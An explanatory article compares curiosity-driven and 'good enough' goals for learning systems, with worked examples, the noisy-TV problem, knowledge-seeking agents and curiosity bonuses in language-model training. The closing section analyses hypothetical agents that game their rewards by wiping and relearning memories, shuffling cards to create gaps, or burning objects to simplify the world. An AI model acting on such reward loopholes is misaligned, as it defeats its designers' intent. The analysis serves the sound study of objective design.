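# Deficiency-driven and sufficiency-driven goals for learning systems

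## What the two kinds of goal are

A deficiency-driven goal makes a learning system act for as long as it perceives a gap, here a gap in its knowledge. A sufficiency-driven goal is met once the system's performance reaches a stated level or range, and further improvement earns no credit. A robot has a deficiency-driven goal if it keeps exploring a building while any room is missing from its map. A mail-sorting program has a sufficiency-driven goal if it practises until it misreads at most one address in a thousand, then moves on to sorting the mail.

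A learning algorithm does not by itself determine how much learning is enough, so someone has to choose between these designs or mix them. The choice affects how long a system runs, how much data and computing power it uses, and what it does once it is good at its job.

Both names are descriptive labels, and researchers use other terms. They study systems that act on gaps in their knowledge under the names curiosity, intrinsic motivation (the learner generates its own reward) and knowledge-seeking agents (whose only aim is to learn about their environment). They study goals of "enough" under the names satisficing (accepting an option that is good enough), aspirations (values that an agent tries to match, not exceed, in expectation) and homeostasis (keeping a quantity near a set point, as a body does with its temperature).

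### Agents, rewards and maximisers

An agent is anything that perceives and acts. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define one by a function that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns its next action. They put no conditions on the agent's internal workings, so a thermostat qualifies. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, uses a narrower definition: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An ordinary computer process does not assess whether it is worth running for another minute. Something outside it sets its limits, and its termination is, in Foster's words, "never a decision to be weighed". When a program works out its own course of action in pursuit of a goal, the point at which it should finish depends on the goal.

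Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out in the standard way. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A reward is a number that scores an action taken in a state. The expected total reward of a policy π, starting from state s₀, is

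V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)],

where E averages over whatever chance there is in the environment and in the policy itself. A maximiser is an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected total reward. Decision theorists write "utility" where Murphy writes "reward", but the rule of choice is the same. A maximiser need not know everything, since the average runs over its own beliefs. It does need time to think, and for that reason Russell and Subramanian hold that perfect maximisers do not exist outside trivial environments. Real systems approximate them.

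A standard way for a task to end in this framework is for the environment to enter a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives no reward. Murphy calls a task with such a state episodic. One of Murphy's examples is a row of five cells with a reward of 1 for entering the cell at one end, after which the agent can get no more reward. A continual task has no terminal state, and the sum of rewards may grow without end. A common remedy is to discount, which means multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ a little below 1. This keeps the total finite as long as the single rewards are bounded. It also favors reaching rewards sooner, since with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. But discounting does not end the task. With the same γ, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100, and it always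 has more reward to gain.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. Money and computing power can be instrumental goals. Knowledge can be either kind. If a robot maps a building in order to deliver parcels, the map is useful only insofar as it improves the deliveries. But the robot's designers could instead reward the mapping itself, which would make it a final goal.

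Extrinsic reward depends on success at an outside task, whereas intrinsic reward depends on the learner's own state, such as its surprise. Murphy presents intrinsic reward as a way to get useful behaviour when there is no external signal, or when the signal is so sparse that the agent hardly ever receives it. In the sparse case, the designer uses exploration as a means to getting the outside task done, but the learner earns reward directly for exploring and keeps earning it after the task is solved, unless the designer phases that reward out.

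### Where the ideas come from

The idea of acting on a deficit is older than computing. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, developed in the 1940s, held that a bodily need such as lack of food creates a tension, or drive. The animal acts to reduce the tension, rests when it is gone, and learns whichever action relieved it. This idea was easy to extend from food to information because psychologists had already written about gaps in knowledge. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace that notion to William James, who wrote of "an inconsistency or a gap" in 1890, and then to Daniel Berlyne, who suggested in 1960 that curiosity arises when uncertainty or missing information makes an animal uncomfortable.

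People seek out curiosity, for example by buying detective novels, which is hard to explain if curiosity is a discomfort. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, faulted earlier accounts for not explaining this behavior or identifying which situations produce curiosity. He proposed that curiosity is a kind of deprivation, brought on by thinking, that arises when a person perceives a gap in knowledge or understanding. The gap is between what the person knows and what they want to know, and either can change without the other.

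Kang, Hsu and colleagues, including Loewenstein, argue in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* that a little knowledge sharply raises the level of knowledge a person wants. The gap between what the person knows and wants to know therefore widens at first, and narrows only once they know a good deal. To test this, they had nineteen students at the California Institute of Technology read forty trivia questions in a brain scanner, guess each answer, and rate their curiosity and confidence. Curiosity was low when students had no idea of the answer or were sure of it, and peaked at around 50% confidence. For three quarters of the students, the estimated peak fell between 45% and 55%. In a separate experiment, the more curious students were, the more willing they were to give up scarce tokens or waiting time for an answer, as people do for a reward.

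These results fit the information-gap account well, though the samples were small and came from one rather unusual university. The experiments also used trivia questions, which each have one answer, so they could only have observed curiosity that ends once the question is answered.

It is less clear how far the comparison with appetite goes. Wiggin, Reimann and Jain take it quite literally in *Curiosity Tempts Indulgence*. In their experiments, unsatisfied curiosity turned into a general desire for rewards and tempted people to indulge themselves. But Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* reports a newer view that boredom and curiosity are not related in the way hunger and fullness are. People become curious when they are not bored, and they will give up things they enjoy in order to learn something. On this view, noticing a question is enough to make someone curious, without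 any prior want.

The idea of "enough" has a separate origin, in economics and the study of organisations. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) recalled a 1934–5 field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds jointly and agreed about their purpose, but quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Simon's economics books suggested that they should compare what an extra dollar achieved on each side, but nobody could measure this. The two managers did not share even a rough picture of the playgrounds. One saw a green oasis in a grey city, and the other saw a place where children played under adult guidance. So each judged spending by a goal of his own that he could connect to action.

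In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people who cannot calculate the best option sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first satisfactory one. For example, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He takes the first offer of at least $15,000, so he never has to rank all the offers he might have had.

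The method can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. He looked for a clearly won position rather than the best move, and had to examine fewer than a hundred lines.

Simon called accepting any option that meets a threshold satisficing, and an agent that does this is a satisficer. The threshold is the agent's aspiration level, a notion Simon took from the psychology of Kurt Lewin and others. The level rises when the agent finds good options easily and falls when it finds few.

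The economist George Stigler gave a rival account of when to stop looking. Writing in 1961 about buying a second-hand car, he had the buyer search until the cost of looking further equals the expected return. Simon had derived the same condition in 1956, but objected that it requires knowledge the searcher does not have. In the house example, the best acceptance price on any day equals the expected sale price if the house stays on the market and the seller sets later prices optimally. To calculate that price, the seller needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of all later offers. A seller who starts high and adjusts as offers come in does not need this information.

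Satisficing is close to having a sufficiency-driven goal, but Simon's seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon himself raises this objection to his two-valued score. Two of his answers are that the seller does not face both offers at once, and that the score may be a fair approximation to a finer one in which extra money adds little. On both answers, the seller still prefers more money. He settles because looking further is costly or difficult. An agent with a sufficiency-driven goal has no such preference, because the two prices score the same. If search becomes easy, Simon's seller raises his aspirations, but an agent with a fixed sufficiency-driven goal has no reason to.

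In the mid-1990s, Russell and Subramanian thought that Simon's work on satisficing was valuable as a description of real decision makers but had produced no general framework for designing decision makers.

### What starts the system and what lets it stop

For any goal, it helps to ask what starts the system acting and what, if anything, lets it stop. Stopping here means reaching a state, possibly a temporary one, in which the goal gives no reason for further action.

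A deficiency-driven goal is defined mainly by what makes a system start pursuing it, and a sufficiency-driven goal mainly by what makes the system stop. One goal can therefore fit both definitions. With hunger, a deficit starts the eating and satiety ends it, until the next deficit some hours later. Curiosity about a single trivia question also starts from a gap and ends with an answer.

When the goal is knowledge in general, whether an agent that acts on gaps ever finishes depends largely on the size of its world. If the agent faces a panel of twenty switches, each of which works one lamp, it knows the panel after twenty trials. The gap has closed, so it stops acting, although nobody gave it any idea of "enough". In a library where each book answers one question and raises two more, the same agent will never finish, even though its goal and what triggers it to act are unchanged. If it begins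 with one open question, it has n + 1 after n books, so the more it reads, the further it is from finishing. An agent that studies people, markets or the natural world almost certainly faces a growing number of questions too.

Golman and Loewenstein draw a related distinction in *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*. They treat an information gap as a question that has many possible answers and that a person knows they cannot settle. They associate specific curiosity with filling such gaps and diversive curiosity with opening them. An agent that has reason only to fill gaps can run out of them in a small world, whereas one that also has reason to open gaps creates more to fill.

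A learner with a sufficiency-driven goal may also never stop. Suppose a student needs 60% to pass, then 70% on the next paper, and so on, with harder papers once the marks can go no higher. The student always has a definite level that counts as enough, and often reaches it, but never finishes studying. Simon's moving aspirations are somewhat similar, but they also fall in a harsh environment, which limits the escalation. A fixed target may also prevent stopping if it is out of reach. A program with a target of 5% error, on data too noisy for any program to get below 6%, will practise forever unless someone relaxes the target or switches the program off.

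Deficiency-driven and sufficiency-driven goals differ in the standard against which a gap is measured. Both involve a gap, since any shortfall from a standard is a kind of deficit. For example, a learner with 20% error and a 5% target is acting on a gap of 15 percentage points. A gap measured against a stated level closes when performance reaches that level, provided the level stays fixed, while a gap measured against complete knowledge closes only if complete knowledge is attainable. Loewenstein measures the gap against what a person wants to know, which is itself an aspiration level, so human curiosity can behave in either way depending on how that level moves.

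The term "maximiser" describes how an agent chooses, whatever its reward is for. Maximisers are often never satisfied, but they don't have to be. Murphy describes goal-conditioned tasks in which the reward is 1 when the agent has reached the goal state and 0 otherwise. If such a task ends at the goal, a maximiser gains nothing by doing better than the goal.

### A classifier that can always run another experiment

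Suppose that a program sorts images into two classes, and that it can improve by running experiments, each of which supplies some new labelled images. Its error rate after n experiments is

e(n) = 0.5 × 2^(−n/10).

Its error starts at 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and halves with every ten experiments without ever reaching zero. Each experiment removes about 6.7% of the remaining error.

With a target of 5%, the program has to continue until 2^(−n/10) is at most 0.1, so n must be at least 10 × log₂10, or 33.2. It stops after 34 experiments, with an error of 4.7%. Another experiment would have reduced the error by a further 0.3 percentage points, but reductions below the target don't count toward the goal.

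If the program instead has no target and minimises e(n) + 0.001n, each experiment adds a penalty equal to 0.1 percentage points of error. The program should continue as long as the next experiment reduces the error by more than that. The 51st experiment reduces it by 0.105 points and the 52nd would reduce it by only 0.098, so the program stops after 51, with an error of about 1.5%.

Finally, suppose experiments carry no penalty and the program is rewarded for reducing its remaining uncertainty, measured by its error rate. The program never stops experimenting. Its error is about 0.05% after 100 experiments and roughly one in two million after 200, but there is always a little more reward to gain. Its total reward can never exceed 0.5, its initial error rate. A limit on total reward therefore does not make an agent stop if the agent can keep getting closer to the limit without reaching it.

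Changing the price of an experiment, or letting the target move, gives a fuller picture:

| What the program does | Experiments before it stops | Error at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for 5% error, at any price | 34 | 4.7% |
| Minimises error plus 1 point per experiment | 18 | 14.4% |
| Minimises error plus 0.1 points per experiment | 51 | 1.5% |
| Minimises error plus 0.01 points per experiment | 84 | 0.15% |
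| Aims for 5%, then halves the target after each pass | Never (it passes at 34, 44, 54 and so on) | None; error keeps falling |
| Earns reward for any reduction in error, experiments free | Never | None; error keeps falling |

A goal of "enough" does not always mean doing less. When experiments have a high cost of 1 point each, the program with the 5% target runs 34 of them, which is more than is worthwhile for anyone who cares about the cost. The cost-minimising program runs only 18. The program with the fixed target stops at the same point whatever experiments cost. The cost-minimising program stops only because experiments cost something, and it runs about 33 more each time the cost falls tenfold. As the cost approaches zero, the number of experiments it runs grows without limit, and it behaves more and more like the program that has no reason to stop. Relying on costs to restrain such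 a system therefore means relying on them not to fall.

The two stopping rules also differ in the information the program needs, which is the point Simon and Stigler disagreed on. The program needs only its present error to apply the 5% target, but to balance cost against gain it has to predict how much the next experiment will help. It can do that here only because the example supplies an exact formula for the curve.

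## How a learner is rewarded for gaps in its knowledge

A real learner has no exact formula for its remaining uncertainty, so its designer must choose a measurable substitute. Four are common: how rarely the learner has visited a state, how badly it predicted what happened next, how far an observation changed its beliefs, and how fast its errors are falling. These measures lead to similar behaviour in small, predictable worlds. When part of the world is random, the behaviour differs, and the choice of measure can determine whether the learner ever runs out of reward.

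### Four measures of a gap

Suppose a machine has two buttons, a left lamp, and a right lamp. The steady button always lights the left lamp. The random button is equally likely to light either lamp. The agent doesn't know how either button behaves. For each button, it considers three hypotheses equally likely: always left, always right, or random.

The simplest measure of a gap is how rarely the agent has visited a state. The agent earns a bonus for each visit that falls with the number of visits N to that state, for instance 1/√N. The bonus shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total keeps growing. 10,000 visits to a single state earn about 200 in all, and 40,000 earn about 400. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses a relative version called novelty, defined as minus the logarithm of the state's share of all visits. This reward need not shrink. An agent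 that divides its time evenly among 100 states earns log₂100, or 6.6 bits, at every step indefinitely (one bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss). Neither reward depends on whether the agent learned anything from the visit.

Prediction error treats a failure to foresee what happens next as the gap. The agent has a model that gives a probability to each possible next observation, and its reward is

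r = −log₂ p(next observation | current state, action),

which researchers call surprisal. An outcome with a probability of one half earns 1 bit, and an outcome the agent was sure of earns nothing. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation. This ranks outcomes in the same way if the model's forecasts are bell curves of a fixed width.

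Information gain treats uncertainty about which hypothesis is true as the gap. Before an observation the agent gives each hypothesis h a probability old(h), and afterwards Bayes' rule gives new(h). The reward is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones:

IG = Σ_h new(h) × log₂(new(h)/old(h)).

If the agent presses either button once and the left lamp lights, the probability of "always right" falls to 0, "always left" doubles from 1/3 to 2/3, and "random" stays at 1/3. The gain is 2/3 × log₂2, or 0.67 bits. The agent gets no reward for an observation that doesn't change its beliefs, however surprising the observation was.

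Under a learning-progress reward, error counts as a gap only while practice is still reducing it. The reward is the model's error before an update minus its error after. If the designer measures every error on the same fixed set of test cases, the intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up, and the total is the starting error minus the final error, as it was for the classifier in the earlier example.

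On the tenth press of each button, assuming that the random one has by then lit both lamps, the agent earns the following:

| Reward | What counts as the gap | Steady button | Random button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit bonus, 1/√N | Few visits | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Failure to predict | 0.001 bits | 1 bit |
| Information gain | Doubt about which hypothesis is true | 0.0004 bits | 0 |
| Learning progress (fall in surprisal) | Error that practice still reduces | 0.0007 bits | 0 |

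Once both lamps have lit, "random" is the only hypothesis left for the random button. Later presses can't change the agent's beliefs about the button, but the agent still earns one bit of surprisal for each press.

### The noisy television

On the machine with two buttons, a thousand presses of the steady button yield 1.6 bits of surprisal in total, compared with about 1,002 for the random one. A television that shows static is similar to the random button. Consider an agent that is rewarded for prediction error and explores a building with such a television in one room. At first everything surprises it, so it goes everywhere. As its model improves, corridors and doors become predictable and stop giving reward. The static keeps giving reward because each picture is independent of the one before, so training doesn't help the agent predict it. Before long the television is the best source of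 reward in the building, and the agent stays in front of it. It then collects less data from the other rooms, so its model of them stops improving.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991, and the first proposed remedy was to reward learning progress instead.

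In the standard demonstration, Burda and colleagues ran agents on curiosity alone, with no outside reward, in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. In 75% of the Atari games, one version of the curious agent collected more points than an agent that moved at random, although points played no part in its training. Another curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers tend to build games so that novelty and success go together.

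None of the games showed the television effect, so they built a nine-room maze that would. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent with only this reward never found the goal in any trial, while an agent also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, though some agents that trained for long enough learned to reach the goal consistently. They report learning curves but no single figure for the delay. The results show that noise can badly distract a curious agent, but an outside reward can sometimes overcome the distraction.

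The effect does not require true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent will stay just as surprised if its model is too weak to learn a pattern or if it cannot see the cause of what happens. A learner of limited ability could therefore get stuck on any part of the world that is too hard for it to learn.

One remedy is to have the agent predict only those features of the scene that help to work out which action it took. This excludes static that the agent cannot affect, but it fails if the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then change the picture. Another remedy is to reward the agent for unfamiliar pictures rather than for unpredictable changes between them. But *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward that avoids the problem when a television flips at random between a few fixed pictures, yet could still hold an agent forever in front of one that shows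 an endless series of new pictures. Rewarding information gain does not necessarily prevent this either. If the agent has open questions about what the later pictures are, each new picture answers one, and a system that sets its own tasks can be in the same position.

A more direct remedy is to subtract the part of the error that training will never remove. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive such a reward. They start from the improvement in the model's error over everything the agent has seen so far, which is expensive to measure because it means testing the model on its whole history after every update. If later rewards count as much as present ones, most of the terms cancel. Each observation then contributes its error at the time of the visit minus its error at the end of training. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so they train a second network, the critic,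 to estimate it:

r = current error − estimated final error.

The learner is rewarded for prediction error if the estimate is always zero, and for learning progress if the estimate is the error after one more update.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells each show a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half show fresh static on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side and takes 35,000 steps, while its model learns to predict the picture in each cell. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable cells at the end, over five runs:

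| What the agent earns reward for | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar pictures (random network distillation) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar positions (random network distillation) | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

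Random network distillation measures familiarity by how well one network has learned to copy the output of another, fixed network. A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07. The agent that sought prediction error ended up with a model no better than this guess on the learnable part of the grid, which it had stopped visiting within the first few thousand steps.

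Learning progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang blame its reliance on a single noisy sample. Another likely reason is that the agent measures both errors on the same picture. A training step on a picture usually makes the model a little better at predicting that picture, even if it is static, so the agent keeps getting a small reward for static. The grid also favors random movement, as they acknowledge, because it has no obstacles and a wandering agent soon drifts into the learnable half. In the nine-room maze, by contrast, the agent without curiosity never arrived. Bhaskara and Wang also left out methods that compare several models or track explicit beliefs, so the experiment does not test information gain.

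### Agents that seek only knowledge

Information gain is easiest to define for an agent that keeps an explicit list of hypotheses about its world. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent of this kind whose only goal is to explore its world completely, with no teacher to give rewards. It lies between two older idealisations, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts by considering every computable hypothesis and giving more weight to simpler ones. Marcus Hutter's AIXI applies the same approach to choosing actions that maximise reward. Orseau's agent has similar beliefs but maximises knowledge rather than reward.

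Part of the motivation was that AIXI can explore too little. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from a fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. As long as that policy earns even a modest reward, AIXI keeps following it and never tests that belief.

There are two main versions of the knowledge-seeking agent, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set out side by side. Let w(ν) be the agent's present probability that ν is the real environment, and let ξ be its overall forecast, which averages the forecasts of all the environments using the weights w. For a given policy, let e stand for everything the agent might observe up to some fixed time. Slightly simplified, the two values are

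entropy-seeking: V_H = −Σ_e ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

information-seeking: V_I = Σ_ν w(ν) Σ_e ν(e) log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)).

The entropy-seeking agent picks the policy whose results it can predict least well, while the information-seeking agent picks the one whose results it expects to change its beliefs most. The information-seeking agent's value, V_I, equals the entropy-seeking agent's value, V_H, minus the uncertainty about results that the agent would expect to have left if it knew which environment it was in.

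Before the first press of the random button, the agent thinks either lamp equally likely, so V_H for one press is 1 bit. If the agent were told which hypothesis was true, it would still have a full bit of uncertainty in one case out of three, so V_I is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67 bits. After both lamps have lit, V_H is still 1 bit, but all of that uncertainty would remain even if the agent were told the true hypothesis, so V_I is zero. The information-seeking agent then has no reason to press the button again, while the entropy-seeking agent has reason to keep pressing it forever.

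If every environment the agent considers is deterministic, knowing the environment would leave no uncertainty, so the subtracted term is zero and the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents behave alike. Leike and Hutter note that both learn well in such environments, but that noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent in stochastic ones. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the information-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* to handle randomness. They proved that it does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take.

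The entropy-seeking version also depends on how the designer handles environments that may end, where the probabilities of the next observation add up to less than one. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible environments and two actions. One action has a 10% chance of producing a signal that shows which environment is real. The other has a 50% chance of producing a signal that is the same in both. If the designer uses the raw probabilities, the informative action scores 0.43 and the useless one 0.5, so the agent learns nothing. If the designer rescales the probabilities to add up to one, the informative action scores 1 bit and the useless one zero.

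Nobody can build either agent exactly, because no program can compute the agent's beliefs. Leike and Hutter proved that a program could get closer to the right choice of action the longer it ran, but could not determine how close it was. The definitions are mainly useful as a standard that shows what a reward for knowledge would do if the learner never mistook noise for something it could learn.

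### When curiosity is finite

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves that an agent's expected information gains over its whole life cannot add up to more than the entropy of its starting beliefs, a measure of how much it does not yet know. This entropy is Σ_h old(h) × log₂(1/old(h)), where old(h) is the probability the agent first gives to hypothesis h. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the entropy is log₂1,024 = 10 bits. If the agent can ask reliable yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, it gains 1 bit per question, so after ten questions it knows the answer and can gain no more information.

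The limit applies to the expected total, so a single run can exceed it when early evidence misleads the agent and later evidence corrects it. With the random button, the agent's starting beliefs have an entropy of 1.58 bits, but if it sees the left lamp and then the right one, it gains 0.67 bits and then 1.58, for a total of 2.25 bits.

As with the classifier, a finite total does not always mean a finite search. If each answer to the agent's questions is wrong 11% of the time, an answer is worth at most half a bit, so the agent needs at least 20 answers on average to gain 10 bits. But it never gains quite all 10, because a long run of wrong answers always remains possible, so it keeps asking forever for smaller and smaller rewards.

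The proof puts a finite limit on what an agent can expect to learn only if the agent's starting entropy is finite, and for Leike and Hutter's agents it is infinite. These agents give each computable environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Up to a constant factor, this universal prior gives every hypothesis at least as much weight as any computable set of beliefs would. Some computable sets of beliefs spread their weight so thinly over an infinite list that their entropy is infinite, so the entropy of the universal prior is infinite too. Leike and Hutter avoid infinite values by giving their knowledge-seeking agents a finite lifetime.

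Even so, an agent can learn only a limited amount about any single world. If the world's shortest description is K bits long, the agent's weight on the true environment starts at 2^(−K) and can't rise above 1, so it can grow by at most K bits. But the agent doesn't know K in advance, and when it averages over all the possibilities, the gain it can expect has no upper limit.

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, combines such an agent with a rule for when it knows enough. It uses both an outside reward and the information-seeking value. At each point it calculates how much it could still expect to learn. If this exceeds a threshold, it explores for a while, and otherwise it takes a step towards the outside reward. The threshold slowly falls towards zero, so BayesExp never stops exploring permanently, but exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

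*Intelligence and Unambitiousness* uses the finite case more directly. Its agent explores by letting a human mentor take over for an episode, with a probability that is at most a constant times the information it expects to gain. Since that information has a finite total, the probability tends to zero.

### Information gain in practice

Working systems have to approximate information gain, and the approximation can bring the television problem back. Mantiuk and colleagues compared three rewards on small grids with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava: novelty, information gain and empowerment. Empowerment measures an agent's control as the amount of information its choice of action carries about the next state. If three actions lead reliably to three different places, empowerment is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. If the agent slides in a random direction whatever it does, empowerment is zero.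 Unlike novelty and information gain, empowerment does not depend on a gap in knowledge, because an agent can have full control of a state it already knows perfectly.

The first agent kept a simple table of what each action had led to. Over 10,000 steps, it discovered the most states when rewarded for information gain, but it often died because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slide, and slid into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment, the agent stayed where it started and never died. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice after recognising that it couldn't control its movement there, so it discovered more states per death.

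The second agent, based on a system called Dreamer, learned its own internal description of the grid from images. Information gain now worked well on predictable grids and badly on random ones. In one environment where the walls moved at random, the agent fixated on them and rarely reached the goal. Novelty failed for a different reason. The agent's internal description kept changing slightly, so familiar places kept counting as new. In later tests on unfamiliar grids, novelty and information gain did best when the grid was predictable, and empowerment did best when it was random. The combined rewards generally matched or beat the single ones, though their advantage was smaller than with the simple table.

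Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that in practice information gain often fails to distinguish noise from ignorance, though in theory it should. But much of the failure probably comes from the formula they used for the Dreamer agent. It compares the agent's beliefs about its *current state* before and after the agent sees the image, and leaves out its beliefs about how the world works. With the random button, the agent would give each lamp a probability of one half, then see which one had lit. The divergence between its beliefs before and after would be 1 bit on every press, which is the same as the surprisal. The information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues would earn nothing, because its hypotheses about the button would not have changed. So the result is stronger evidence against a common shortcut than against information gain itself. Still, designers use the shortcut because the exact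 quantity would take far too much computation.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Researchers have recently added such rewards to the training of language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes solutions to problems, for example in mathematics, and a program checks the final answers. Models trained this way tend to settle too early on a few familiar ways of answering. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to counter this by rewarding curiosity.

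They first considered counting how often the model had used each line of reasoning. Since the model almost never writes the same text twice, they converted each solution into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, hoping that different kinds of reasoning would land in different cells. Most solutions landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts were of little use for identifying new reasoning.

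They then tried two other signals. One is the model's surprise at its own solution, which is the average of −log p over the words (more exactly, word fragments) that it wrote. The reward for a solution becomes

total = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise),

where r is the reward for the answer and α scales the surprise. The cap |r|/κ, with κ set above ω, keeps the bonus smaller than the reward itself, so the model cannot turn a penalty into a gain by writing something strange. The weight ω usually falls during training. Among correct solutions the unusual ones earn more, and among wrong solutions the confident ones lose more.

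The other signal needs a critic, a part of the system that estimates how much reward a partial solution will lead to. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model for partial solutions on which the heads disagreed. They proved that, in a simplified setting, this disagreement estimates a visit-count bonus.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The baselines were two standard training methods, GRPO, which has no critic, and PPO, which has one:

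| Training | Average score on the four sets | AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| GRPO with a surprise bonus that ends partway | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a constant surprise bonus | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| PPO | 46.5% | 36.0% |
| PPO with disagreement among 16 heads | 48.6% | 41.9% |

Curiosity adds a modest gain of about 2 points to the average score. The untrained model averaged 9.2%, so ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On AIME 2024, a competition set of 30 problems, the surprise bonus raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once by 6.6 points, or about two problems. Dai and colleagues report this gain as about 8 points. They give no error bars and tested only one small model on one subject.

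With a constant weight, the bonus brought no average gain over plain GRPO, and the model's behaviour kept fluctuating. Gradual reductions in the weight gave averages of 48.7% and 49.7%, but the best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. A model can always write something unlikely, so its surprise at its own words is not really a gap in its knowledge, and the designers had to decide when it had explored enough. Disagreement among the heads behaves more like a gap, because it fell steadily during training as the model kept meeting similar solutions and the heads came to agree about them.

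## What an agent that seeks knowledge for its own sake has reason to do

How a designer measures a gap in knowledge determines whether noise can distract the learner. It matters just as much whether the reward depends on the gap's current size or on how much of the gap the agent has just closed. An instruction such as "reduce your ignorance" could mean either, and the two versions can give an agent opposite reasons for action.

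### Closing gaps, avoiding them and making them

Suppose a robot stands in an empty room, and behind a closed door are twenty unfamiliar objects. Opening the door takes no time, identifying an object takes one step, and the robot runs for 100 steps. It can also wipe an object from its memory, which takes one step and has no other cost. Its total score depends on the reward as follows:

| How the robot scores | Leaves the door shut | Opens it and identifies everything | Then keeps wiping and relearning |
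|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a point per step for each unidentified object in view | 0 | −210 | −250 |
| Loses a point per step for each unidentified object in the building | −2,000 | −210 | −250 |
| Gains a point for each object it identifies | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Gains a point when the number of unidentified objects in the building falls by one, and loses a point when it rises by one | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If only the objects in view count against the robot, it should leave the door shut. It loses no points in the empty room, but if it opens the door it loses 20 points in the first step, 19 in the second and so on. This is the dark-room problem: an agent that tries to minimise its surprise can do best by finding a dark, silent room and staying there. On the machine with two buttons, an agent that loses points for surprisal soon presses only the steady button.

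Counting every object in the building removes the problem, but the designer can do that only by knowing what there is to find. If the agent has an explicit list of hypotheses, the designer can avoid this requirement by using the entropy of the agent's beliefs as the penalty. The agent never expects an observation to increase that entropy, so it has no reason to avoid looking. But a penalty for ignorance about the present state of the world also gives the agent reason to make the world simpler when that is quicker than learning about it. If the robot could burn all twenty objects in one step, it would lose 20 points instead of 210.

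A reward for each identification gives the robot a reason to open the door and no reason to burn anything. Once it has identified all twenty objects, it needs new gaps in its knowledge to earn more. It could look for them in other buildings, but if forgetting carries no penalty, it can earn a point every two steps by repeatedly erasing what it knows about one object and identifying it again. An agent with a perfect memory can also create gaps. If it is rewarded for each bit it learns about the order of a pack of cards, it can shuffle the pack, look through it to gain about 226 bits, and shuffle again.

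The last reward in the table subtracts as many points for opening a gap as it adds for closing one, so wiping gains nothing overall. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, wiping loses points, because the subtraction comes first. However, burning the objects would now gain the full 20 points in a single step, unless the designer specifies that only learning can close a gap.

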